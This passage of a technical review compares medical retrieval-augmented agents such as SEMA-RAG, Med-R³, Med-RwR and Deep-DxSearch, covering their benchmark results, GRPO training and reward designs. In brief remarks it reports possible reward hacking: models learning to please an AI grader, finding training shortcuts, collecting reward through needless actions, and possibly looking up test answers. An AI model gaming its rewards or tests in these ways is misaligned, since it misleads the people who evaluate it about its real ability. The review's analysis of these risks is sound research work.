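### Three roles and a check on sufficiency

*SEMA-RAG* (Huang, Chen and Cheng, 2026) divides the work among three roles, using the same language model with a different prompt for each.

The interpreter writes the first query and a short outline of the question, covering what the user wants to know, the main medical terms, and constraints such as pregnancy or time in hospital. The explorer retrieves 16 passages and judges whether they are enough to choose an answer. If not, it identifies the most important gap and writes up to three new queries, each of which can return another 16 passages. By default, it stops after two rounds of retrieval even if the evidence is still insufficient. The arbiter then writes a report of the supporting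 and conflicting evidence, with sources, and bases its answer on that report.

If the first search for the methotrexate patient returned only general pages on mouth ulcers, the explorer should detect that none of them covers the two drugs together. It could then search for an interaction between them.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this process with the case of a man who develops pneumonia on his seventh day in hospital after a stroke. With single retrieval, the model DeepSeek-V3.1 received passages about pneumonia caught outside hospital and chose the wrong bacterium. In SEMA-RAG, the interpreter marked "hospital day 7" as a constraint. After the first search, the explorer identified that the passages didn't distinguish bacteria by length of stay. A second search returned evidence that *Staphylococcus aureus* is common in pneumonia that begins after five or more days in hospital, and the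 arbiter correctly chose it.

The team tested five models on five question sets, including MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA without its usual source abstracts. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Memory | Single retrieval | i-MedRAG | SEMA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 | 71.5 | 79.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.7 | 76.9 | 77.0 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 73.6 | 72.4 | 73.6 | 78.3 |
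| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.7 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 78.1 |
| GLM-4.0-Flash | 53.1 | 60.1 | 58.3 | 63.8 |

SEMA-RAG's average gain was 6.8 points over single retrieval and 10.4 over answering from memory. Without Gemini, the average gains fall to 5.2 and 7.2 points. Gemini's memory score looks suspiciously low. It answered only 58% of the medical MMLU questions correctly from memory, fewer than GLM-4.0-Flash, yet with SEMA-RAG it had the highest MedQA score of the five models, 90.4%.

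i-MedRAG was less successful in Huang and colleagues' tests than in earlier ones. For two of the five models, its average score was lower than that of single retrieval. With DeepSeek on MedQA, it scored 74.8%, below the 77.5% the model scored without retrieval. Xiong and colleagues had tuned the number of rounds and queries on 100 sample questions, whereas Huang and colleagues used the method's official settings.

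Removing parts of SEMA-RAG gives some idea of where its gain comes from. With DeepSeek on MedQA, ordinary single retrieval scored 77.1%. SEMA-RAG limited to one search scored 83.6%, so the interpreter and arbiter helped even without a follow-up query. A second round raised the score to 90.0%, but going beyond two or three rounds brought no further improvement. Removing the interpreter from the full system lowered the score to 85.5%, and removing the arbiter lowered it to 86.5%.

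The gains also extended beyond multiple-choice questions, at least compared with single retrieval. On 500 HealthBench questions, DeepSeek's accuracy score rose from 31.3 to 37.2 and its completeness score from 30.2 to 38.3. In 200 simulated medical dialogues, its accuracy rose from 52.5 to 61.5. Huang and colleagues do not give memory-only scores for these two tests.

### More searching or more computation?

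These systems call the model repeatedly, so some of their advantage could come from extra computation. The table compares the tokens used per question. The Medbullets results, on practice questions for the US licensing examination, come from Wu and colleagues and count only the tokens the model wrote. The MedQA results come from Huang and colleagues and count all tokens, including those the model read.

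| Test and model | Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medbullets, Qwen3-8B | One answer from memory | 51.0 | 449 | 5.6 |
| | Vote among 20 answers | 51.9 | 9,016 | 22.0 |
| | MA-RAG | 59.1 | 8,810 | 41.1 |
| MedQA, DeepSeek-V3.1 | One answer from memory | 77.5 | 714 | 2.5 |
| | Single retrieval | 77.1 | 2,265 | 3.2 |
| | i-MedRAG | 74.8 | 21,517 | 8.8 |
| | SEMA-RAG | 90.0 | 19,488 | 9.5 |

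MA-RAG averaged 62.2% across all seven tests, compared with 56.7% for voting among 20 answers, which generated about the same amount of text. Choosing the best of those 20 answers with MA-RAG's trained classifier gave an average of 58.5%.

Search accounts for less of the gain in a stricter comparison. Wu and colleagues gave the same classifier to a system that revised its answers over several rounds but never searched. That system scored 56.5% on Medbullets and 20.4% on MedXpertQA, and MA-RAG scored 2.6 and 1.8 points higher. Each difference amounts to only eight or nine questions, so chance could account for much of it.

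Searching more often doesn't help by itself. When Wu and colleagues made Qwen3-8B search after every sentence it wrote, its average accuracy fell to 53.8%, lower than when it answered from memory. FLARE, an earlier method that searches when the model has low confidence in its next words, averaged 56.1%, slightly less than single retrieval. What the model searches for and how it uses the results seem to matter more than how many times it searches.

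The evidence for SEMA-RAG is harder to interpret because Huang and colleagues did not compare it with voting. The i-MedRAG result shows that using about 20,000 tokens does not guarantee a gain, but DeepSeek might still have improved by voting among many answers. The second round also lets the model write better queries and can increase the number of passages from 16 to 64. A single search that returned 64 passages would have helped separate these effects.

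The team also did not test a system that always ran the second round, which would have shown what the sufficiency check contributes. SEMA-RAG averaged 3.4 retrievals per MedQA question. A question needs one retrieval if the first round is enough and four if the explorer writes three more queries, so the check must have sent about four in five questions to a second round. The average number of model calls implies the same share.

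### Can a model catch its own mistake?

The most direct test of reflection would be to plant false passages among the search results and count how often the model rejected them, but none of these medical studies did this. Their examples show models detecting missing information, which is different from detecting that a plausible passage is wrong.

In *Can Language Models Critique Themselves?*, Ateia and Kruschwitz (2025) ran the same models with and without a self-criticism step in BioASQ, an annual contest in which systems find biomedical papers and answer experts' questions. In the search task, a model wrote a query, read the top ten results, criticised the query and revised it. Scores range from 0 to 1, and systems score higher when they rank relevant documents near the top.

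| Batch of questions | Gemini 2.0 Flash | With self-criticism | Reasoning model | Without self-criticism | With self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.253 | 0.206 | DeepSeek Reasoner | 0.227 | 0.174 |
| 2 | 0.252 | 0.244 | o3-mini | 0.185 | 0.260 |
| 3 | 0.162 | 0.146 | o4-mini | 0.119 | 0.104 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.057 | o4-mini | 0.066 | 0.071 |

Self-criticism made Gemini's searches worse in every batch. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before responding, searched better with it in two batches and worse in the other two. Its effect on answering questions was also mixed, and Ateia and Kruschwitz found no clear improvement overall. Giving Gemini ten examples of successful queries was generally more effective. These results were preliminary, released before the contest's experts had finished rating the answers.

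In a small pilot, the team also tried using an o3 model as the critic. GPT-4o-mini's score on yes-or-no questions fell from 0.911 to 0.833 whether it revised its answers after its own feedback or after o3's. The problem may therefore be partly how a model responds to criticism. The revision prompt labelled the comments "Expert Feedback", although a language model had written them, which may have made GPT-4o-mini more likely to change correct answers.

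Goyal, Seibert and colleagues (2025), in *Biomedical Evidence Retrieval with Agentic RAG and Dual Text Encoders*, tested a search loop on finding articles relevant to a patient's description. If their agent judges the evidence insufficient, it can split the question into parts or shift the query towards the documents that already rank highest. Shifting the query relies on those documents being relevant. In the earlier poison ivy example, it could have moved the search further towards the comic-book character.

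Goyal and colleagues' system ranked the first relevant article higher than the best earlier method in the comparison did, scoring 85.2 against 64.4 out of 100. But only 13.8% of its top ten results were relevant, compared with 22.1% for the earlier method, and it found slightly fewer of the relevant articles overall. In the task of finding similar patients, it had no clear advantage on any measure and again found fewer of the relevant records. Goyal and colleagues did not test the system without the loop, so the loop's effect is unknown.

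SEMA-RAG's check can also pass too early. Huang and colleagues describe a question about a patient with septic shock in which a laboratory clue points to Gram-negative bacteria. The explorer found evidence for Gram-negative bacteria and stopped searching, but two of the four options were Gram-negative and the evidence did not distinguish between them. The arbiter picked the wrong one. Huang and colleagues suggest that the system should keep searching until its evidence supports one option and excludes the other plausible ones. This would bring it closer to closed-loop verification, but they have not tested the change.

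MA-RAG can miss an error when its candidate answers agree, because it then does not search. Wu and colleagues reason that correct answers tend to converge while invented ones scatter, but if the model learned something false in training, all its candidates may repeat the error. Across the seven tests, an average of 22.5% of questions had no correct answer among 20 samples. The paper does not report how many of these questions had wrong answers that agreed. If all eight candidates attributed the methotrexate patient's fever to sepsis, as the haematologist did in Pathak's case, MA-RAG would return that diagnosis in the first round without searching.

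## Training a search policy with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system using feedback on whether its own searches led to a correct answer. The systems described so far lack this feedback and instead search when a prompt or a fixed rule tells them to, or learn when to search by imitating labels from a stronger model.

The medical agents in this section are trained in much the same way as Search-R1, which Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) introduced for general, non-medical questions.

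### Searching in the middle of reasoning

Search-R1 uses the loop of reasoning and searching described earlier. The model writes each query between special markers, and the program adds the top three passages from the search to the text. The run ends when the model answers or reaches a limit on the number of actions. If the model writes neither a valid query nor an answer, the program inserts a sentence telling it to rethink.

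In the prompt, Jin and colleagues told the model that it could search if it lacked some knowledge. They gave no advice on how to judge this or how to word a query, because they wanted to see what training alone would produce.

The reward depends only on the final answer, and is 1 if that answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. Exact matching works well for short factual answers but poorly for medicine. If the reference answer for the methotrexate patient is "full blood count", then "complete blood count", the American name for the same test, would score 0. Developers of medical agents therefore tend to use multiple-choice questions or have another language model judge the answer.

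A finished trajectory contains the reasoning, queries and answer written by the model, along with passages returned by the search engine. If training treated all this text alike, it would also adjust the model's tendency to produce the passages. Jin and colleagues therefore mask the retrieved text, meaning that they leave it out of the update but keep it in the model's input. With a 7-billion-parameter model, masking raised average accuracy on seven sets of general questions from 34.3% to 43.1%.

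The same model's responses became shorter over the first 100 training steps as it dropped filler words. They then grew longer as it learned to search more often.

### The GRPO objective

Jin and colleagues mainly used an older algorithm, PPO, which trains a second model to estimate how well a trajectory is going. They also tested GRPO, the usual choice for the medical agents below. GRPO needs no second model, because it compares several trajectories for the same question. Training adjusts the model to increase this quantity:

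J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Nᵢ) Σₜ min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β D(πθ ‖ πref) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The adjustable numbers inside the model |
| E | The average over training questions and the trajectories sampled for them |
| G | The number of trajectories per question |
| i, t | The i-th trajectory and the t-th token in it |
| Nᵢ | The number of tokens in trajectory i that the model wrote; the sum Σₜ covers only these, which masks the retrieved text |
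| πθ, πold | The model in training, and the earlier copy of it that produced the trajectories |
| ρᵢₜ | The probability that πθ gives to token t after everything before it, divided by the probability that πold gave it |
| Aᵢ | The advantage: how much better or worse trajectory i scored than the others for the same question |
| clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) | The ratio ρᵢₜ, held between 1 − ε and 1 + ε |
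| ε | A small number that limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability |
| πref | A frozen reference copy of the model |
| D(πθ ‖ πref) | The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the reference copy |
| β | The weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference copy |

If rᵢ is the reward of trajectory i, its advantage is

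Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes a trajectory's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If ε is 0.2, raising the probability of a token from a successful trajectory stops increasing the objective once the token is 1.2 times as likely as before. For a token from a failed trajectory, lowering the probability stops increasing the objective once the token is 0.8 times as likely as before.

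In Jin and colleagues' tests, GRPO learned faster than PPO, but its reward collapsed after many steps while PPO stayed stable. Neither was clearly better in final scores. With the 7-billion-parameter model, PPO scored higher on the base version (43.1% against 35.0%), and GRPO scored slightly higher on the instruction-tuned version (39.6% against 38.5%).

### Eight attempts at one question

Group sizes vary. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), for instance, uses eight trajectories per question and allows up to eight retrievals in each. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at the methotrexate question, and two of them end with the correct test. Those two score 1 and the other six score 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The advantages are:

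- correct trajectories: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- incorrect trajectories: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Correct attempts are reinforced more strongly when they are rare. If seven of the eight attempts had been correct, each would have received only +0.38, and the single failure would have received −2.65. If all eight had scored the same, none would have differed from the average, and the model would have learned nothing from the question about how to answer.

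Suppose the first of the two correct attempts searched for the drug interaction and then for the test that detects marrow suppression. The second searched for common causes of mouth ulcers and found nothing useful. It then stated, without a supporting passage, that the antibiotic alone explained the symptoms, and guessed the correct answer, a full blood count.

Every token that the model wrote in either successful trajectory receives the same advantage of +1.73, including those in the useless query and the unsupported sentence. One of the six failed attempts may have found the interaction but then asked for a methotrexate level, in which case its good query receives −0.58.

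In *AgenticRAG-R1*, Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically that an update on a correct trajectory makes a mistaken step within it more likely. Their argument omits the comparison between attempts in the same group, and that comparison weakens the effect. If a useless query appears as often in failed attempts as in successful ones, the updates that make it more likely and those that make it less likely will roughly cancel over many questions, so the query persists. ALstep that tends to accompany correct answers will become more common, whether or not it helped to produce them. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), which describes another medical search agent, also warns that models tend to find shortcuts during this kind of training.

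One remedy is to score the steps separately. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) do this in *FaithMed*, where a language model checks each step against a list of yes-or-no criteria that clinicians helped to write. The criteria cover matters such as whether a search brings in relevant evidence and whether the model assesses what it finds. Training then compares each step with steps that other trajectories took in a similar situation. The advantage of step k becomes

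Aᵢₖ = Aᵢ + λPᵢₖ

where Pᵢₖ is the standardised score of the step and λ is its weight, set at 0.05. The weight is small. If the query about mouth ulcers scored one standard deviation below its rivals, its advantage would fall from 1.73 to 1.68, so training would still reinforce it. The step scores should matter most when all the answers are right or all are wrong, because Aᵢ is then zero.

Rewarding the steps as well as the answer raised average accuracy on seven medical tests from 56.5% to 61.2% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 41.0% to 47.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

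### Med-R³: reasoning first, then retrieval

In *Med-R³*, Lu, Liang and colleagues (2025) designed rewards specifically for medicine and introduced them in stages. They expected that a model would need some skill in medical reasoning before it could recognise what to look up.

The training set has 10,521 questions, including 429 on rare diseases. Most come from US, Chinese and Indian medical examinations. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, attempted each candidate question up to 16 times, and the researchers removed those that were too easy or too ambiguous. They also rewrote the multiple-choice questions as open ones. For each question, they kept about five of DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions and broke these down into linked facts, such as "trimethoprim increases the toxicity of methotrexate".

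During training, the agent made 16 attempts per question and could search a collection of research papers, Wikipedia entries, books and guidelines. Each of the three stages used its own set of rewards:

| Stage | Reward | How the agent earns it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reasoning | Format | 1 for using the required layout |
| | Answer | 2 if correct, 1 if partly correct, 0 if wrong, as judged by the language model DeepSeek-V3 |
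| | Reasoning | Similarity to a worked solution in overall meaning, in the medical terms and relations covered, and in the chains of linked facts |
| | Number of searches | 1 for three or more searches, otherwise 0 |
| 2. Retrieval | Format and answer | As in stage 1 |
| | Evidence quality | The average grade of the retrieved documents, from 6 for the most credible type of evidence to 1 for the least |
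| | Use of retrieval | The share of linked facts in the reasoning that came from retrieved documents |
| 3. Both together | Format and answer | As in stage 1 |

Some of these rewards are crude. An agent that solved the methotrexate case with two well-chosen searches would miss the reward for searching three times. The reasoning reward favours solutions that resemble DeepSeek-R1's, so sound reasoning that differs from them could score poorly. The retrieval rewards measure how credible the documents are and how much the agent uses them, but not whether it looked for evidence against its own answer, so they do not reward closed-loop verification.

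Lu and colleagues tested the method on eight medical test sets. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same data with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the worked solutions, and with *ReSearch* (2025), a general method that uses GRPO without showing the model any examples of reasoning. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Model | Untrained, no search | Supervised fine-tuning | ReSearch | Med-R³ |
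|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.7 | 47.1 | 50.9 | 59.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.7 | 43.9 | 50.0 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.8 | 50.2 | 53.5 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.4 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 64.4 |

The first column probably understates what the untrained models know. In this study, Qwen3-8B scored only 38.4% on MedQA before training and 76.8% after Med-R³ training, whereas Zhang, Sun and colleagues list 79.4% for the untrained model. The two teams must have posed or graded the questions differently, and part of the gain over the untrained models may come from learning to answer in the expected format.

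The comparison with ReSearch is more informative because both methods used the same data to train models to search. Med-R³ scored 5.5 to 8.7 points higher. However, DeepSeek-V3 graded the answers in both training and testing, so a model could have learned to write answers that it scores highly. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that relying on such graders may spread their biases.

The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B with parts of the method removed. The model scored 56.0% with the full method, 51.8% without the reasoning stage, 52.6% without the retrieval stage, and 54.3% without the joint stage. Applying all the rewards at once gave 53.3%, which supports training in stages.

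Removing the reward for covering the right medical terms and relations lowered performance the most, by 3.5 points, compared with 2.3 for the retrieval-use reward and 1.8 for the evidence-quality reward. Much of the advantage over ReSearch may therefore come from closer guidance on what to say, and only part of it from better searching.

### Questions with images

Scans pose an extra problem for search agents because the most useful search term may be something visible in the image but not mentioned in the question. *Proactive Reasoning-with-Retrieval Framework for Medical Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Deep-DxSearch, which reads only text, copied its query from the question and retrieved a general definition.

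Their own agent, Med-RwR, starts from a 7-billion-parameter model that can read images. It first trains with GRPO on text questions from MedQA and MedMCQA, then on about 6,500 questions with images. The second stage combines four rewards:

- **Format (weight 1).** The agent earns one point for showing its reasoning and another if it searches and then answers correctly.
- **Accuracy (weight 5).** The agent earns one point for the correct choice.
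- **Query meaning (weight 0.4).** The score rises when the query and the retrieved text share medical terms with the reference content, and when the query matches the image.
- **Confidence gain (weight 5).** The score rises when the retrieved text makes the model give the correct option a higher probability than it would have without that text.

The confidence reward is meant to directly credit a search for its effect on the answer. The agent gets no confidence reward for a search that doesn't make the correct option more likely, even if it guesses correctly.

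The table shows percent accuracy on three public tests and a new test on heart ultrasound that the team built from practice books.

| | MedXpertQA, images | MMMU, health | MMMU-Pro, health | Heart ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 22.4 | 56.5 | 31.8 | 40.4 |
| Trained with format and accuracy rewards only | 25.1 | 60.0 | 37.1 | 45.3 |
| Trained with all four rewards | 27.2 | 65.5 | 43.7 | 51.1 |

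The choice of documents helped raise the agent's scores. For the public tests, the agent searched explanations of exam questions, along with analyses that GPT-4o wrote while preparing the training data. For heart ultrasound, it searched explanations from practice collections. If these came from the same books as the test questions, the agent may have been able to look up explanations of the questions it was answering. However, it still scored 49.0% on heart ultrasound when it searched PubMed instead, so most of the gain doesn't depend on these explanations. On MMMU-Pro, switching to PubMed lowered the score from 43.7% to 41.3%.

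Med-RwR can also search once more at the end. If the model gives its chosen answer a probability below 0.8, the program retrieves a similar image with its caption and prompts the model to answer again. This raised accuracy by less than one point on each test and raised the model's confidence in the uncertain cases by 0.12 to 0.21 on average. The similar image comes from another patient, so the extra confidence does not reflect any new finding about the patient in question.

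### General training, medical test

Jiang, Fang and colleagues trained AgenticRAG-R1 on general questions that require several facts from Wikipedia, then tested it on MedQA. Besides searching and reasoning, the agent can write a plan, summarise its notes, or backtrack. When it backtracks, the program removes the abandoned step from the model's context so that a mistake the agent notices does not influence later steps. The agent earns process rewards for useful searches and memory operations, capped to stop it from collecting reward through needless actions.

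The team used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a larger model from the same family judged the answers:

| Method | Correct answers (%) | Correct format (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 84 | 39 |
| ReAct, a prompted search loop | 79 | 56 |
| AgenticRAG-R1 | 87 | 92 |

Training added eight points over the prompted loop but only three over using no agent, because the prompted loop had made the base model five points worse. The untrained model could not reliably run a loop of searches without harming its answers, and much of the gain from training came from fixing this.

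The starting score of 84% is surprisingly high for such a small model. Lu and colleagues recorded 22.6% on MedQA for untrained Qwen2.5-7B. Neither figure reliably measures what the model knows, and a gain of three points could depend on how leniently the judge grades answers.

The training questions were not medical, so practice on similar examination questions cannot explain the improvement. It could still come from better general reasoning or, as the jump in correct formatting suggests, from following instructions more closely.

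### Learning by trial or by imitation

Supervised fine-tuning is simpler than reinforcement learning, but it needs worked trajectories, which usually come from a stronger model. In the most direct medical comparison, from Lu and colleagues, ReSearch beat supervised fine-tuning on all four models by 2.3 to 6.1 points, with training data from the same set.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning separately and together. They fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's correct trajectories for 2,650 questions from four of their seven test families, and used training questions from the same four for reinforcement learning. The result on MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, was unusual in a way the overall averages don't show, so the table also gives the average for the other six tests.

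| Qwen3-4B | All seven tests (%) | Without calculations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 49.9 | 55.9 |
| Single retrieval | 50.1 | 56.8 |
| Prompted search | 52.5 | 56.3 |
| Search after supervised fine-tuning | 54.2 | 53.6 |
| Search after reinforcement learning, answer reward only | 56.5 | 59.5 |
| Search after both | 57.4 | 56.9 |

Imitation nearly doubled the score on calculations, from 29.6% to 57.8%, but made the model worse on the other six tests overall. Reinforcement learning improved both the calculation score and the overall result on the other tests. Combining the two gave the best average of these six methods, but only because of its score on calculations. The smaller model benefited more from the combination, reaching 46.0% with both methods and 41.0% with either one alone. This may be because a weak model needs examples before it can produce enough successful searches to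 learn from.

Wang and colleagues likewise found that imitating worked examples was a poor first stage of training for Med-RwR. When they replaced reinforcement learning (GRPO) on text questions with supervised fine-tuning on such examples, the final MMMU-Pro score fell from 43.7% to at most 36.7%. This comparison is less exact because the examples came from existing reasoning datasets built on the same question sources. On general questions, Jiang, Fang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning scored much higher than imitation, averaging 33.6 out of 100 compared with 22.4. Imitating examples before reinforcement learning raised the average slightly, to 35.2.

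These studies favour reinforcement learning over imitation, but they do not show that it works by improving the search. Practising on thousands of examination questions may instead make a model better at answering that type of question.

### How much of the gain comes from search?

Training a second copy of the same model with reinforcement learning but no search tool would separate these effects. It would use the same questions, reward and number of updates, so the difference between the two trained models would show what search adds. A third copy, trained with passages from a single retrieval, would show whether choosing the searches matters or whether having any passages is enough.

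Jin and colleagues ran the first of these comparisons on general questions. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 18.1% from memory, 27.6% after reinforcement learning without search, and 43.1% after reinforcement learning with search. Training alone therefore added 9.5 points, and search added another 15.5. Search would probably account for a smaller share of the gain on medical examinations, because current models answer most MedQA questions from memory, whereas these general questions ask for facts that the model mostly did not know.

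Among the medical studies here, only Wang and colleagues compare an agent trained to search with a model trained only to reason. The search agent did better with two different base models, one of which had already had medical training. However, all of the questions came with images, and the agent could search the specially prepared explanations.

For text questions, Lu and colleagues offer a looser comparison. They tested three models that other teams had trained from Llama-3.1-8B to reason about medicine without searching, and the models' average scores ranged from 50.5% to 52.5%. ReSearch, which trained the same base model to search, averaged 50.9%. Med-R³ reached 59.0%, but its training also used the detailed reasoning rewards. The models without search learned from different data, so the comparison is inconclusive, but it gives no sign that learning to search was enough to produce a large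 gain.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues found that, with calculations left out, prompting the 4-billion-parameter model to search added only 0.4 points over answering from memory, and reinforcement learning added another 3.2. They did not train a version without search, so the 3.2 points could come from better searches, better use of the retrieved passages, or practice with similar questions.

Another way to isolate search is to train the searcher and leave the answering model unchanged. *s3* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a searcher to write queries, select useful documents and decide when to stop. A separate model then answers from the selected documents. The reward is that model's accuracy with those documents minus its accuracy with the top three results for the original question. Only the documents differ between the two measurements, so any improvement must come from them.

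The team trained the searcher on 2,400 general questions and tested it on five sets of medical questions. The searcher retrieved text from Wikipedia, and Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, produced the answers.

| Source of documents | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 65.3 |
| Single retrieval | 65.1 |
| Searches by Search-R1 | 63.5 |
| Searches by s3 | 68.3 |

A trained search policy added about three points here, almost all of them on MedQA and MedMCQA. On the other three tests, the score with s3 was within about one point of the score without retrieval. Search-R1's searches lowered the average on these medical tests, at least with Wikipedia as the only source, even though Jiang, Xu and colleagues found that they helped an unchanged answering model on general questions.

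## Rewarding the search as well as the diagnosis: Deep-DxSearch

Deep-DxSearch gained far more from its sources than s3 did, but its task is different. It must name a patient's disease from their symptoms, without a list of options. Its training rewards useful searches as well as correct diagnoses.

Qiaoyu Zheng and colleagues describe Deep-DxSearch in *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning*, which they revised in February 2026. The main accuracy figures, physician study and failure analysis below come from the revision. The reward formulas, the scores for each set of cases and the ablations (tests that remove parts of the system) come from the original version, where the agent's overall scores are within about three points of the revised ones.

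### Five actions

| Action | What the agent writes | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | An analysis of the evidence so far | Nothing |
| Look up | Up to ten diseases | The typical symptoms of each |
| Match | A list of symptoms | Records of similar patients, with their diagnoses |
| Search | Up to three queries to PubMed, Wikipedia or medical textbooks | Passages, which another language model shortens if necessary |
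| Diagnose | Up to five diseases | Nothing, and the run ends |

The prompt allows one lookup, three matches and two searches per case, although the paper's own example contains two lookups.

The lookup source, which the paper calls a guideline, is mainly a list of each disease's typical symptoms. Language models condensed the entries for common diseases from health websites, and the rare-disease entries come from Orphanet, a catalogue of rare conditions.

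To match patients, a program turns every symptom into a list of numbers, as a retriever does with passages. It then compares the query q with each record r:

Sim(q, r) = (1/|q|) Σⱼ maxₖ cos(e(qⱼ), e(rₖ))

Here |q| is the number of symptoms in the query, e(·) is the list of numbers for a symptom, and cos measures how similar two lists are. The program finds the closest symptom in the record for each symptom in the query, then averages the similarities. Extra findings in the record do not lower the score. If the methotrexate patient's query listed only mouth ulcers and fever, a record that also included a very low white cell count would get the same score whether or not this patient had one.

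The paper illustrates the actions with a 51-year-old man who had drunk heavily for 15 years. He had a low platelet count, an enlarged liver, high blood pressure and a new irregular heartbeat. The agent first looked up alcoholic liver disease and two other conditions, and judged that none fitted well. It then matched six of his findings against the patient records and got back a scattered set of diseases. When it narrowed the query to low platelets, high blood pressure and the irregular heartbeat, the results included a patient with acute myeloid leukaemia. The agent looked up that disease and two related ones, searched the literature on alcohol and low platelets, and ranked acute myeloid leukaemia, the confirmed diagnosis, first.

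### What earns a reward

Zheng and colleagues trained the agent with GRPO and gave it no worked examples beforehand. The reward for matching is

M = 0.5h − min(0.1n, 0.3)

where n is the number of match queries, and h is 1 if any returned record has the patient's true diagnosis and 0 if none does. The agent therefore pays for each of its first three queries, but one useful result more than covers the cost. To encourage varied exploration, consecutive queries must differ by at least two symptoms. A run that breaks this rule loses both the matching reward and the diagnosis reward.

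The reward for searching is

S = (m/T)^(1/3)

where T is the number of tokens in the name of the true diagnosis and m is the number of those that appear among the diseases in the agent's search queries. The cube root makes partial matches generous, so half the tokens earn 0.79.

The reward for the diagnosis is

D = 0.2 + 0.6s + M

where s measures how closely the answer matches the true diagnosis, in the same way as S. The total reward is

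R = σ(w₁M + w₂S + w₃D), limited to between 0 and 1

The format coefficient σ is 1 if the run follows every layout rule and 0 otherwise. One rule requires the agent to name at least one disease, so an agent that declined to diagnose would receive no reward.

In the final stage of training, the weights are 0.3 for matching, 0.3 for searching and 0.4 for the diagnosis. Suppose the true diagnosis is methotrexate toxicity, and each of four runs makes two sufficiently different match queries:

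| Run | M | S | D | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a patient with the same disease, names the disease in a search, diagnoses correctly | 0.3 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.83 |
| Same matching and search, but an entirely wrong diagnosis | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| Finds no such patient, never names the disease in a search, diagnoses correctly | −0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| As above, but an entirely wrong diagnosis | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

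A lucky guess now receives less than a third of the reward given to a wrong diagnosis after a productive search. This largely removes the problem in the earlier GRPO example, where a guess and a well-founded answer received the same advantage.

But the search reward depends on the words in the query, not on what the search returns. An agent that searched for sepsis to rule it out would earn nothing for that search. The matching reward gives credit for finding a patient with the true diagnosis, but none for finding evidence against a competing diagnosis. These process rewards encourage the agent to look for information about the correct diagnosis, but not to carry out closed-loop verification.

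When all the rewards were combined from the start, the model optimized for one and not the others, so Deep-DxSearch was trained in stages. The first three stages gave a weight of 0.9 to the rewards for searching, matching and diagnosis in turn, and 0.05 to each of the other two. The matching stage improved the final diagnoses more than the diagnosis stage did.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar cases

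In the revised paper, the agent's first diagnosis was correct for 42.2% of common-disease cases, compared with 24.0% for GPT-4o using the same corpus. For rare diseases, the agent scored 52.5%, compared with 34.0% for DeepSeek-R1. On rare-disease cases from Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai, which the team kept out of training, the agent scored 46.3%, compared with 45.1% for MAC, a system in which several language models act as consulting doctors.

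The original version separates the effect of training from the effect of having the corpus. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the first diagnosis was correct for three systems built on the same model, Qwen2.5-14B. The prompted agent had the same actions and sources as the trained one.

| Cases | No search | Prompted agent | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC, common diseases | 8.8 | 13.2 | 35.2 |
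| PMC-Patients, common | 17.7 | 24.4 | 40.3 |
| MedDialog, common | 17.9 | 24.7 | 48.8 |
| MIMIC, rare diseases | 7.9 | 16.5 | 52.1 |
| RareArena, rare | 6.5 | 10.1 | 28.1 |
| RareBench, rare | 18.1 | 34.7 | 70.5 |
| Mendeley, common (not used in training) | 22.2 | 26.6 | 31.1 |
| Xinhua, rare (not used in training) | 20.0 | 27.6 | 35.1 |

Training added between 16 and 36 points on the six sets that also supplied training cases, but only 4.5 and 7.5 points on the two that did not.

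Part of the larger gains may come from learning how to name diseases. A diagnosis counts as correct only if its name matches the reference, apart from permitted modifiers such as "acute" or "type I". "Fatty liver" is marked wrong if the reference is "hepatic steatosis", unless the source vocabulary links the two terms. This rule probably understates the untrained model's diagnostic ability, and training teaches the agent the expected names by rewarding matching tokens.

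The lead over MAC at Xinhua is too small to mean much. The original version used 798 Xinhua cases, and in a set that size 1.2 points is about ten patients. That version also gives the 14-billion-parameter agent two scores on these cases, 35.1% in a comparison of training methods and 45.2% in a comparison with other systems, and the gap between them is much larger than the lead over MAC. The agent had a clearer advantage when a correct answer anywhere among its five diagnoses counted, scoring 61.8% in the original version against 51.4% for MAC and 54.2% for MedRAG, the single-retrieval toolkit.

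### Records from the same sources as the test

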